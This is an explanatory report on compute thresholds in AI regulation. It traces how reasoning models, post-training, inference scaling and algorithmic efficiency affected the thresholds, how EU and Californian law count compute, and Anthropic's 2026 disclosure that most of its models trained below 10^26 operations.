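The experts were much less sure that compute thresholds should exist. Their average agreement that some thresholds should be based on training compute was 0.28, compared with 1.13 for capability and 1.07 for risk. They disagreed with each other more about this statement than any other in the survey. On average, they opposed a single compute threshold (−0.53).

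Respondents in the private sector tended to disagree that compute thresholds should identify systems for scrutiny (−0.17), while other respondents tended to agree (0.79). This may be partly because companies would have to pay for much of that scrutiny. Only about a fifth of the respondents who gave their sector worked in business.

The survey has some weaknesses as a test of the proposers' views. Two of its authors, Schuett and Robert Trager, also co-wrote the 2023 paper by Anderljung and colleagues, which had 24 authors. The questionnaire had no direct question about whether thresholds are a good idea, and the survey's authors acknowledge that it may have implied they are. A separate public consultation drew 45 participants. Of those, 25 described compute as an imperfect proxy for risk, and 26 wanted to combine compute thresholds with other kinds of threshold. Three thought compute thresholds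 were enough alone, and four strongly opposed them.

The surveyed experts also cared less about early information than the proposers did. They strongly agreed that someone should check before a system's release whether it exceeds any threshold (an average of 1.46), but agreed less with checking before training (0.46), when compute has its clearest advantage over capability evaluations.

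## Late 2024 to 2025: reasoning models and the question of which compute to count

Training compute has an advantage over capability tests only if the developer can add up the operations before training starts. In 2024 this was fairly simple, because nearly all the operations went into pre-training. Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training. Within a year of their August revision, at least one leading developer was reportedly using as much compute after pre-training as during it.

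### The advice of 2024

Heim and Koessler gave three reasons for counting only pre-training compute. First, scaling laws described how performance depends on pre-training compute, so nobody had evidence to support a rule based on a larger total. Second, fine-tuning usually took about 1 percent as much compute as pre-training, and about 14 percent in the largest case they knew of, apart from a small robotics model called Swift. Third, developers fine-tune the same model many times, and other companies then fine-tune it again. Recounting compute for every version, perhaps with new reports and evaluations, would be extremely burdensome and would bring many more companies under the rules.

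They knew that post-training could improve a model a great deal, but they expected the gains to have a limit. They thought post-training was unlikely to let a model "leapfrog" others that had used orders of magnitude more pre-training compute, partly because some of the techniques work better on larger models. If so, post-training would improve all models without much changing their ranking, and pre-training compute could still be used to identify the strongest.

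Heim and Koessler accepted that pre-training might one day matter less for a model's final capabilities, but they expected any such shift to be gradual.

### What reasoning models changed

In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. The announcement included a chart showing that o1's scores in a mathematics competition rose with the compute used for reinforcement learning and with the compute used for each answer.

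Epoch AI compared o1 with GPT-4o, the model OpenAI probably built it on. GPT-4o scored 48 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and o1 scored 77 percent. On the hardest level of a mathematics test, the score rose from 50 to 95 percent. Epoch AI's best guess is that the extra training used less than 10 percent as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training. Using the same compute for more pre-training would have barely changed the scores. Some of the gain came from o1's longer answers rather than the extra training.

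The Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025. An experimental version, R1-Zero, scored 10 percent on a mathematics competition at the start of reinforcement learning and 71 percent after 8,000 steps. According to Epoch AI, the reinforcement learning took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training.

Post-training was therefore still a fairly small part of total compute in the first reasoning models, much as Heim and Koessler had described, but they underestimated how much a small amount could achieve. Responding to o1 in Hyperdimensional's *An Extraordinary Alien*, Dean Ball wrote that thresholds based on training compute "are probably going to fail".

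Reinforcement learning's small share of training compute did not last either. Epoch AI's *How Far Can Reasoning Models Scale* reports that in January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that spending on reinforcement learning was "small for all players". But compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute grew four- or fivefold a year. At those rates, reinforcement learning that starts at a tenth of pre-training compute would match it in about five months. When xAI released Grok 4 in July, it had reportedly used roughly as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training.

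The most recent estimates show a much larger shift to post-training. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, a November 2026 talk, presents figures from the analysis firm SemiAnalysis for Anthropic and OpenAI combined. Pre-training fell from 67 percent of the two companies' compute in early 2024 to 7 percent in the last quarter of 2026, while post-training rose from 5 percent to 55 percent. Excluding all other uses, such as serving customers, post-training's share rose from about 7 percent to 89 percent. The later figures are estimates for whole companies and probably include experiments and abandoned runs, so they do not show how much compute went into any one model.

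### Did post-training leapfrog pre-training?

OpenAI's models provide a fairly direct test of the leapfrog forecast. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, had much more pre-training than GPT-4o but no reasoning training like o1's. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o scores 129, GPT-4.5 scores 137 and o1 scores 142. So o1 outscored a model from a later generation of pre-training.

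Heim and Koessler had written about skipping *multiple* generations, and the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 was probably about one. But according to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI kept using GPT-4o as the base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and post-training alone drove 18 months of gains. GPT-5 scores 150 on the index, 21 points above GPT-4o, whereas the extra pre-training in GPT-4.5 added only 8.

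Part of the forecast still holds. Epoch AI notes that reasoning training needs a strong pre-trained model to start from. SemiAnalysis adds that Anthropic, xAI and especially Google made significant gains from more pre-training over the same period, so the company with the larger base model may still lead once everyone does reasoning training. But a regulator who ranked models by pre-training compute in early 2025 would have put GPT-4.5 well above o1, even though o1 did better on most tests of mathematics and science.

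The change was also quicker than Heim and Koessler expected. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The acceleration began five months before o1's release, so reasoning models cannot explain all of it.

### A total that changes during training

Caputo (2025), a working paper on AI regulation, explains that while progress came from pre-training, regulators could guess roughly what a new model would be able to do from the resources that went into it. They stood to lose this ability as progress shifted to reinforcement learning. A developer chooses the number of pre-training tokens in advance, but in reinforcement learning the model produces the tokens as it attempts problems. The developer can decide how many attempts to run, but not exactly how long they will be, and may keep training as long as the scores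 improve.

A hypothetical version of Heron has one trillion parameters and only 10 trillion pre-training tokens, so its pre-training takes 6 × 10^25 operations. The developer then plans 200 million attempts at problems, averaging 15,000 tokens each. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter and learning from it takes about six, so the attempts add 8 × 10^12 operations for each of 3 × 10^12 tokens, or 2.4 × 10^25 operations. The planned total is 8.4 × 10^25, and the developer concludes that a threshold of 10^26 does not apply.

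During training, Heron learns to solve harder problems by reasoning for longer, and the average attempt turns out to be 30,000 tokens. Reinforcement learning then takes 4.8 × 10^25 operations and the total reaches 1.08 × 10^26. A second model of the same size also reads and grades each attempt, which takes another two operations per parameter for each token. The table gives the total under three ways of counting:

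| What the regulator counts | Planned total (operations) | Actual total (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 6.0 × 10^25 | 6.0 × 10^25 |
| Pre-training and reinforcement learning | 8.4 × 10^25 | 1.08 × 10^26 |
| Both, plus grading | 9.0 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 |

If the regulator counts reinforcement learning, Heron crosses the threshold five-sixths of the way through it, when the model probably has most of its new abilities. Any security the law requires above 10^26 would come too late to protect earlier versions of the model, though Egan and Heim's early warnings would help. The warning at 50 percent of the threshold would come before the end of pre-training, and the one at 80 percent would come less than halfway through reinforcement learning.

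Counting only pre-training compute avoids the problem, since the developer knows that figure from the start. Heron would stay below a threshold of 10^26 however much later training it received. With the tenfold safety margin that Heim and Koessler suggested, the threshold would be 10^25 and would cover Heron before its training began. The regulator would know in advance which models were covered, but would have to examine more harmless ones.

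The case for leaving out later training also got stronger in one respect, because an operation of reinforcement learning and an operation of pre-training improve a model by different amounts, and the difference changes quickly. In o1, reinforcement learning improved the model far more per operation than pre-training did. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, estimates that it has since become very inefficient. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale*, he calculated from OpenAI's benchmark results that developers need about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times as much compute per answer. He thinks such increases were possible only because developers started with almost no reinforcement learning. Grok 4 used about 10^26 operations after pre-training, but Ord thinks this did not improve its performance much.

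A plain sum of training compute would therefore have understated the change that later training produced from GPT-4o to o1, and overstated the change that xAI got from its much larger effort. Heim and Koessler were wrong that the later training would stay small, but right that nobody had a law relating the combined total to performance.

### What lawmakers decided to count

European lawmakers chose to count total compute anyway. Recital 111 of the AI Act, part of the explanatory text that precedes its articles, counts all computation used for methods "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", such as pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training examples written by another AI model). Heim and Koessler knew of this recital and argued against it.

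In its guidelines of July 2025, the European Commission follows the recital. It counts everything a provider does to a model after the large pre-training run, even after release, as part of the same model's development, and asks the provider to estimate the total compute before that run starts. Uncertainty in the estimate rarely matters for frontier developers under the European rules. Heron's pre-training alone used six times the threshold of 10^25, so its provider would have to notify the Commission whatever it planned to do next. The uncertainty matters more for developers of mid-sized models, who may cross the threshold only in post-training.

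Under the guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of a new model, with a provider's duties, if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the company cannot find out the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk. This addresses Heim and Koessler's worry about recounting compute after every small change. For example, a bank that fine-tunes Heron using one percent of its original training compute would not become a provider.

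But reasoning training can use much less than a third of the original model's compute. Turning DeepSeek's base model into R1-Zero took about a fifth of the compute used to train the base model, so another company doing the same work on the published base model would have stayed below the threshold. The rule also depends on how much compute the original model used. A company that adds 5 × 10^24 operations to a model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 exceeds a third, while one that adds 2 × 10^25 to a model trained with 8.4 × 10^25 does not, although it uses four times as much compute.

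Two months later, in September 2025, California enacted SB 53, a transparency law that covers models above 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer, according to the text in AGORA, a database of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Heron would therefore become a frontier model under the California law during reinforcement learning.

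The law defines a frontier developer as anyone who has started training such a model and "has used, or intends to use" enough compute. A developer that plans 1.2 × 10^26 operations is covered from the first day, while Heron's developer, which planned 8.4 × 10^25, would be covered only once its plans or its total passed the threshold. The delay does no harm for some duties, such as publishing a report on a new frontier model, which is due by the time the developer releases the model and knows the total. It matters more for companies that also meet the law's revenue test, because they are required to have published safety and security practices that apply to their frontier models.

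SB 53 is less clear about companies that build on another company's model. A model's compute count includes the original training run, but a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough compute to meet the threshold. A start-up that makes a small change to a very large published model therefore seems to fall outside the definition.

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update these definitions. It must consider how well developers can tell before training whether the law will apply to them, "with an aim toward allowing earlier determinations if possible". The legislature thus wanted to count total compute and also give developers early notice.

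| Rule | Pre-training | Later training by the same developer | Synthetic data | Answers to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heim and Koessler's advice (2024) | Counts | Does not count | Does not count | Does not count |
| American executive order (2023), as Epoch AI describes it | Counts | Counts | Does not count | Does not count |
| European recital and guidelines | Counts | Counts | Counts | Does not count |
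| SB 53 (2025) | Counts | Counts | Not mentioned | Does not count |

Even the broadest of these rules can leave out compute that improves a model. Epoch AI's main example is distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". DistilBERT, an early student, kept 97 percent of its teacher's abilities and took 3 percent of the compute used to train the teacher. Regulators typically count only the student's training. Lambert reports that in 2026 several developers began to train many specialist models, each with its own reinforcement learning, and then distil them into one. If Heron's developer did this with ten specialists, it is not obvious whether the compute used for all ten would count towards Heron's total.

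A broader count of compute would not always put a leading model above the threshold. Anthropic has said that most of its 2026 models used less than 10^26 operations, and *backslashN's Shortform*, a forum post (backslashN, 2026), reports a clarification that this figure includes post-training.

### Compute spent on answers

All the rules leave out inference compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for research and training and the other half to serve users. Leaving out inference made sense when each answer took little compute, because serving more users did not make the model more capable. But reasoning models can do better on a question if the operator uses more compute to answer it.

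Ord set out what this means for regulation in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (February 2025), warning that rapid growth in inference could "derail" governance through training-compute thresholds. The October revision, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, is milder and says that this growth could "potentially undermine" the thresholds. The Centre for the Governance of AI, where Heim and Koessler had written their advice, published the revision.

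Ord relies on an estimate that ten times as much compute per answer can help as much as 3 to 10 times as much pre-training. A model trained with 10^24 operations might then use 10,000 times the usual compute on an answer and perform like a model trained with 10^27. But four tenfold increases, each worth between 3 and 10, multiply to between 81 and 10,000, so by this estimate the small model would perform like one trained with anything from about 8 × 10^25 to 10^28 operations. The low end of that range is below the American threshold.

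The gains also tend to stop after a few orders of magnitude, though developers are raising that limit. OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model.

Cost limits the danger somewhat, since few people could afford to multiply the price of every answer by 10,000. But Ord points out that some of the worst misuse needs only a few answers. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon might ask a small number of questions and pay a great deal for each, and a model well below the threshold could then be as useful to them as one above it. The developer cannot report the compute used to answer these questions before training, because the user decides how much to use, perhaps years later and on their own chips.

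Ord does not conclude that governments should abandon thresholds. Models trained with more compute also benefit from inference, so the most capable systems will probably still be those trained with a lot of compute. Evaluators should test a model with as much inference as its users might buy. Ord notes that the European code of practice already requires providers to take inference into account.

Ord also considers a two-part threshold. The rules would cover any model with more than 10^26 operations of pre-training, and any model with more than, for example, 10^24 if its developer had also trained it to use long reasoning. If Heron's developer planned this reasoning training, the second part would cover Heron before its training began. This would restore the early notice that could be lost by counting total compute. But at Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, 10^24 operations cost about $700,000,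 so the rule would reach far smaller companies. Officials would also need to decide which kinds of post-training qualify, and Ord accepts that this would make the threshold less clear.

The alternative is to rely more on capability tests that assume a large inference budget. Ord thinks European law leaves room for this, because the Commission can designate a model based on its capabilities, while SB 53 does not.

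Developers can also use inference internally to produce training data. A reasoning model can use a lot of compute to generate high-quality examples, and the developer can train the next model on them to give equally good answers with less compute. Ord expects the compute for this to count towards the European total, but warns that the Act requires oversight only when a provider puts the model on the European market. A company could therefore improve a model greatly and use it internally without outsiders knowing. SB 53 covers part of this gap by requiring large developers to give the state a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

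## 2025: keeping the rules on developers with large budgets

Ord's two-part rule would reach smaller companies, but the proposers of thresholds had wanted from the beginning to avoid burdening them. Because compute is expensive, a high enough threshold spares start-ups and university laboratories without lawmakers having to write an exemption.

### What a training run cost in 2024

Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million, and 10^25 about $7 million. They assumed that H100 chips rent for $1.80 an hour, a price they considered rather optimistic. At about 10^15 operations a second per chip, 10^26 operations take about 28 million chip-hours, which would cost $50 million if the chips always ran at full speed. The $70 million estimate therefore implies that the chips run at about 70 percent of their rated speed. Epoch AI assumes 20 to 60 percent in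 its forecasts, and at 50 percent the same run would cost about $100 million.

These prices cover only the chips for the final pre-training run. Heim and Koessler left out salaries and all other compute, such as experiments and post-training, and assumed that the developer could rent enough chips. To finish 10^26 operations in 100 days, a developer would need about 23,000 H100s running at half their peak speed. Epoch AI estimates that each H100 cost $24,000 to $48,000 in 2023, including its share of servers and networking, so buying them would cost between about $560 million and $1.1 billion.

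In 2024, a threshold of 10^26 therefore exempted almost everyone except the largest technology companies and their best-funded rivals. The European threshold of 10^25 exempted fewer developers, since a start-up could raise $7 million in a good funding round.

### Cheaper chips

A fixed threshold protects small developers less each year because compute gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite research which found that price-performance, the number of operations a dollar buys, doubles every 2.1 years for AI chips. Epoch AI's median forecast is a little slower, at 1.3 times a year. Starting from the 2024 estimates, the same amounts of compute would cost:

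| Year | 10^25 operations, doubling every 2.1 years | 10^26 operations, doubling every 2.1 years | 10^26 operations, 1.3 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $7 million | $70 million | $70 million |
| 2026 | $3.6 million | $36 million | $41 million |
| 2028 | $1.9 million | $19 million | $25 million |
| 2030 | $1 million | $10 million | $15 million |

At the faster rate, a developer in 2030 could cross the American threshold for not much more than it cost to cross the European one in 2024. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, has already objected to the lower threshold. In November 2026 he said that a proposed American cutoff of 10^25 could burden smaller developers and help richer ones, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

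### How many models cross a fixed threshold

In spring 2025, Kumar and Manning estimated how many models the thresholds would cover in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They forecast how much compute the whole industry would use for training each year, then divided it among models of different sizes in proportions based on past years. They expected between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26. They also expected each year to add more such models than the year before. The low end of their range for 10^25 is about triple the 33 models that Epoch AI had counted by June 2025.

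Epoch AI's forecast, published a month later, starts with the largest training run. It multiplies the money that developers invest in chips by the chips' price-performance and by the length of the run. In the median scenario, investment grows about threefold a year, price-performance 1.3-fold, and the length of the run by about 13 percent. The largest run therefore grows roughly in line with the historical trend of 4.6 times a year. Epoch AI then assumes that other models trail the largest one by about the same margins as in the past, and counts those above each threshold. The results for 10^26 depend heavily on how the industry develops:

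| Scenario | Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | Models above 10^26 by 2027 | Models above 10^26 by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | About 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | About 80 | 528 |

The median passes 80 models by 2028, so by the end of that year it would be in the upper part of Kumar and Manning's range or above it. The agreement is fairly close, given that Epoch AI counts only notable models (those that are state of the art, widely cited or otherwise important). It also counts a model and its post-trained versions once. DeepSeek's R1 and its base model are a single entry, while a regulator might count them as two.

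Both forecasts may be too high for the 10^26 threshold. Epoch AI's median forecast was 10 models by 2026, but according to CSIS, Epoch's estimates showed only three by May of that year. The estimates may miss some models because developers now publish fewer details. Several leading models of 2026 also used less compute than the trend suggested.

The forecasts are also more useful for estimating a regulator's workload than for estimating the burden on small companies, because thirty models above 10^26 might come from five rich companies or from thirty start-ups. In Epoch AI's median scenario, most of the growth in compute comes from bigger investments and much less from cheaper chips, so many of the new models would come from developers with very large budgets. Epoch AI did not forecast the number of developers but listed it as a priority for future work.

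### A threshold relative to the largest run

Kumar and Manning also tested a threshold that moves with the largest training run so far and covers every model within one order of magnitude of it. Under this threshold the number of models covered hardly grows, with a median forecast of 14 to 16 a year from 2025 to 2028. Epoch AI used a similar definition, models with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute, and its median forecast is 11 in 2030. Its conservative and aggressive scenarios give 3 and 56, so a regulator's workload might not be light.

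A relative threshold would protect small developers better as time passed. Suppose the largest run is 5 × 10^26 operations and the threshold is a tenth of that, 5 × 10^25. Reaching it would cost about $35 million at Heim and Koessler's prices. If the largest run grows 4.6-fold in a year, the threshold rises to 2.3 × 10^26, and reaching it would cost about $124 million even if chips became 1.3 times as cost-effective.

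But one very large run could exempt everyone else. If a dozen companies train models with about 3 × 10^26 operations and a thirteenth uses 5 × 10^27, the threshold rises to 5 × 10^26 and the dozen fall below it, even though their models are no safer than before. A regulator with the power to override the formula could prevent this, and Heim and Koessler thought regulators should have that power in any case.

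### Why updating pulls in two directions

As the European Act's updating clause showed, there is reason to raise a threshold as compute gets cheaper and to lower it as training methods improve. The strength of the case for lowering it depends on how much algorithmic efficiency improves, and estimates of that vary widely.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. They then related a model's capability C to its training compute F:

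C = k × ln F + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the training methods. When b rises, the compute needed to reach the same C falls by a factor of e^(rise in b ÷ k). They estimated k at 0.168 from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because each generation has several sizes trained with the same methods. For the most capable models, b rose by about 0.297 a year, so the compute needed to reach the same C fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six, each year.

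The estimate is very uncertain, mainly because of k. Two generations of Llama imply savings of four- or fivefold a year, and the third implies twentyfold. The full range is 1 (no improvement) to 50. The earlier estimate, that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, gives about 2.5-fold a year.

For a model as capable as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, these rates give the following requirements two years later. The costs assume that price-performance doubled every 2.1 years:

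| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed after two years | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | $36 million |
| 2.5-fold | 1.6 × 10^25 | $5.7 million |
| Sixfold | 2.8 × 10^24 | $1 million |
| Fiftyfold | 4 × 10^22 | $14,500 |

At the central estimate, a capability that cost $70 million in 2024 cost about $1 million in 2026. To keep covering that capability, a regulator would have had to lower the threshold from 10^26 to 2.8 × 10^24, which would have reached companies with a seventieth of the original budget. To keep covering only runs that cost at least $70 million, the regulator would have had to raise it from 10^26 to 1.9 × 10^26. The two thresholds are about 70 times apart after two years and, at the same rates, almost 5,000 times apart after four.

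The sixfold figure probably overstates what a small developer can do, because it describes the most capable models, whose developers keep many of their methods secret. A university laboratory would have to wait until someone published those methods. Ho and colleagues also assumed that methods improve equally fast at every scale, but did not have the data to test this.

Heim and Koessler recognised the conflict in 2024 and called it a possible regulatory dilemma. They thought efficiency gains set only an upper limit on how fast a threshold might need to fall. If society gets better at handling attacks, or if AI helps defenders more than attackers, a given capability becomes less dangerous and the threshold can fall more slowly, or even rise. For example, a model that finds flaws in old software is less dangerous once people have replaced that software. This is a reason not to lower the threshold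 automatically, but regulators would need evidence that society had adapted.

They also argued that cheaper chips let more people train a model with 10^26 operations but do not change how dangerous that model is, so a regulator who raises the threshold to exempt those people accepts more risk. Heim and Koessler therefore thought that the European Act's reference to "increased hardware efficiency" as a reason for updating the threshold might reflect a misunderstanding.

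In comments on a draft of California's policy report, LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier* (2025) warned that a threshold might cover harmless models and miss dangerous ones at the same time. Moving the threshold cannot correct both mistakes, because raising it excludes some harmless models but misses more dangerous ones, and lowering it does the reverse. A lawmaker who wants to exempt small developers and still cover capable models needs a second criterion.

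### Adding a cost test: SB 1047

California tried a training-cost threshold first, in SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill originally covered any model trained with 10^26 operations and any model likely to be as capable as one trained with that much compute in 2024. The second criterion would have kept the law focused on capability, but it would have covered smaller and smaller companies over time. If training efficiency improved sixfold a year, a developer who spent $1 million on training in 2026 could have been covered.

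In *SB 1047 What You Need to Know with Anjney Midha*, from the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the start-up investor Anjney Midha objected that a fixed count "or equivalent" would soon cover many more models than those of the technology giants, because algorithms were improving and computing costs were falling. His point about algorithms is right only for the "equivalent" part, since better algorithms let developers stay below a threshold that counts only operations. Cheaper compute does bring more developers above it.

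State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, dropped the bill's equivalence clause and added a cost test, so that it covered only models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. "We're not looking to cover startups," he said, as reported in Transformer's *Wiener*. The newsletter thezvi judged in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that the change severely weakened the bill.

AGORA's text of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) left developers to reasonably assess the cost of training, using average cloud prices when training began. That assessment could determine whether the bill covered a model. Heron, the hypothetical model that used 1.2 × 10^26 operations, cost $84 million to train at Heim and Koessler's $1.80 per chip-hour, so the bill would not have covered it. At $2.20, it would have cost about $103 million and the bill would have applied.

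The amount of compute needed to meet the cost test would have risen as computing got cheaper, without any decision by officials. In 2024, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. By 2028 it would buy about 5.3 × 10^26, and the bill also raised the dollar amount with inflation. This would have kept small developers outside the law, but it would also have exempted every model trained with more than 10^26 operations but fewer than the rising limit.

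From 2027, a state agency would have reset the compute threshold every year, taking into account the compute used to train models known to be dangerous. But it could not have changed the $100 million minimum training cost. If the agency had found that models trained with 3 × 10^24 operations were dangerous and lowered the threshold to match, the cost minimum would still have exempted nearly all of them. The bill therefore put protecting small developers ahead of updating the threshold.

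### Adding a revenue test: SB 53

The state's next law, SB 53, uses company size instead. According to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, amendments in July 2025 added a revenue test of $100 million "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". By September the figure was $500 million, according to the committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The change was one of several ways legislators had narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns.

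The law has two tiers. A frontier developer that earned more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, together with its affiliates, is a large frontier developer. The full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) gives the two tiers these main duties:

| Duty | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new frontier model, such as its intended uses | Yes | Yes |
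| Report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments for each new frontier model | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes |

A start-up that crosses 10^26 operations therefore has little paperwork, which makes falling chip prices less of a problem. The state still learns that the model exists and hears about serious incidents. This is better than SB 1047's cost test, under which a developer just below the limit would have had no obligations.

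Revenue also gives the early notice that the proposers valued, because a company knows last year's revenue before it starts a training run. But the figure can be out of date by the time the model is finished. If Heron's developer earned $300 million in 2026 and, thanks to Heron, $2 billion in 2027, it would not become a large frontier developer until January 2028, perhaps a year after Heron's release. A company with no sales would count as small even if it had raised $2 billion from investors and could easily afford a safety team.

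*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* had pointed out problems with such tests in June 2025. It recommended choosing a threshold to suit the purpose of the rule, and accepted that revenue or the number of employees might suit a rule meant to encourage start-ups. American labour law, for example, exempts businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue from some record-keeping. But the report advised against using general company-size tests to decide which AI developers to regulate. It said that small organisations, such as DeepSeek, can build influential and possibly risky models. A size test might also cover huge companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI.

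SB 53 avoids the second problem because a company must meet both tests. A supermarket chain with billions in revenue has no duties unless it trains a very large model. The compute test also protects large universities, whose income from tuition, grants and hospitals can exceed $500 million. The first problem remains, and the legislature acknowledged in the law's findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

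Changing the scope of SB 53 would take legislation. An earlier version of the bill let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers it covered, but legislators replaced that power with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology. The department must consider, among other things, whether "large frontier developer" still describes well-resourced companies. LawAI had warned in April that updating mechanisms would probably be dropped from Californian AI legislation unless they had committed supporters. SB 53 kept a review, but this is weaker than the power SB 1047 would have given its agency.

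Other states have followed California's approach. New York's law also has a revenue test, and Illinois has since passed a frontier AI law. According to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, all three laws centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. AEI considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Transparency rules also do less harm when they cover a company by mistake, since that company mostly has to write reports.

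### Regulating the company instead of the model

The revenue test in SB 53 exempts smaller companies from the heavier duties, but it doesn't extend those duties to models trained with too little compute. For example, a company with $5 billion in revenue might have one model trained with more than 10^26 operations and a newer, more capable one trained with 5 × 10^25. The company would be a large frontier developer, but its published framework would only have to cover the first model, because the second used too little compute to count as a frontier model.

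Some proposals would therefore drop the compute test. Andreessen Horowitz's *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-Based Thresholds* argues for using revenue to exempt what the firm calls "Little Tech". The firm invests in such companies, so it has an interest in exempting them. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to regulate large developers as companies is broader, with rules for how a company manages risk across all its work.

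If lawmakers did this, the company's duties could cover its efficient model as well as its large one, and better algorithms would no longer exempt a developer's models. Officials would not need to decide which operations count or revise the threshold every year. They would still need to define which companies are AI developers, or the supermarket chain would be covered again.

A company test would do less about a small developer that builds a dangerous model for $1 million. A plain revenue threshold would exempt that developer however capable its model was. A compute threshold low enough to cover it would also cover many harmless start-ups and laboratories. The European Commission could designate such a model individually, but under SB 53, California would have to pass a new law to cover it.

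## 2026: frontier models trained below the threshold

Large developers can also train capable models with fewer than 10^26 operations. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than that. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心, reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, made the same statement on X. McCandlish added that many of the models had used far less compute, and that outsiders tended to overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models.

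The 2020 paper on scaling laws, which first got policy researchers interested in compute, lists Kaplan and McCandlish as its first two authors. They have not renounced those laws. The laws describe what happens when a developer uses more compute with the same methods, and Anthropic changed its methods.

### What better algorithms did to the count

Kaplan attributes most of the growth in capabilities in recent years to rapid improvements in algorithms. Total training compute is therefore much less informative about a model than its pre-training loss.

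A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations at the end of 2026 would be at half the American threshold. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that methods become six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a developer using the methods of late 2024 would have needed 36 times as much compute to match the model, or 1.8 × 10^27 operations. At the older estimate of 2.5 times a year, the developer would have needed about 3 × 10^26. On either estimate, the model would be stronger than any that a developer could have trained with 10^26 operations when lawmakers were settling on that threshold.

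Kaplan expects the gap to widen. As AI research becomes more productive, a developer that doesn't limit its own pace might stay at the frontier without any training run above 10^26 operations. It would still need enormous amounts of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, and Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research. But the law counts only the operations that go into one model, which leaves out most of a company's research compute.

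In October 2025, soon after California enacted SB 53, researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, had warned that efficiency gains could bring more capable and riskier models under the 10^26 threshold. Their example was the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its latest models were below the threshold, but American government testers had found them far easier to hijack than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The next example of models falling under the threshold came from Anthropic itself.

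A model trained with less than 10^26 operations is not a frontier model under SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act, so SB 53's duties on release reports and safety frameworks do not apply to it. Anthropic can still choose to apply its safety procedures to these models.

### What Anthropic left out

Kaplan and McCandlish did not name the models below 10^26 or give a total for any of them. "Most" could mean six models out of ten or nine out of ten, and the difference matters because Anthropic sells models of several sizes. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes estimates of training compute, pointed out in a comment on backslashN's post about the disclosure that the statement could be true even if Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26. He guessed that Opus 5.5 probably did too, and that several earlier Opus models did not. If that is right, the American threshold still covers the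 strongest models Anthropic has released.

The statement also covers only released models. Kaplan's charts include three models that Anthropic had not released, dated August, September and November 2026, and the November one has the lowest loss of any Claude model. Kaplan confirmed that it was the strongest model Anthropic was using internally. Nobody outside the company knows whether training it took more or less than 10^26 operations.

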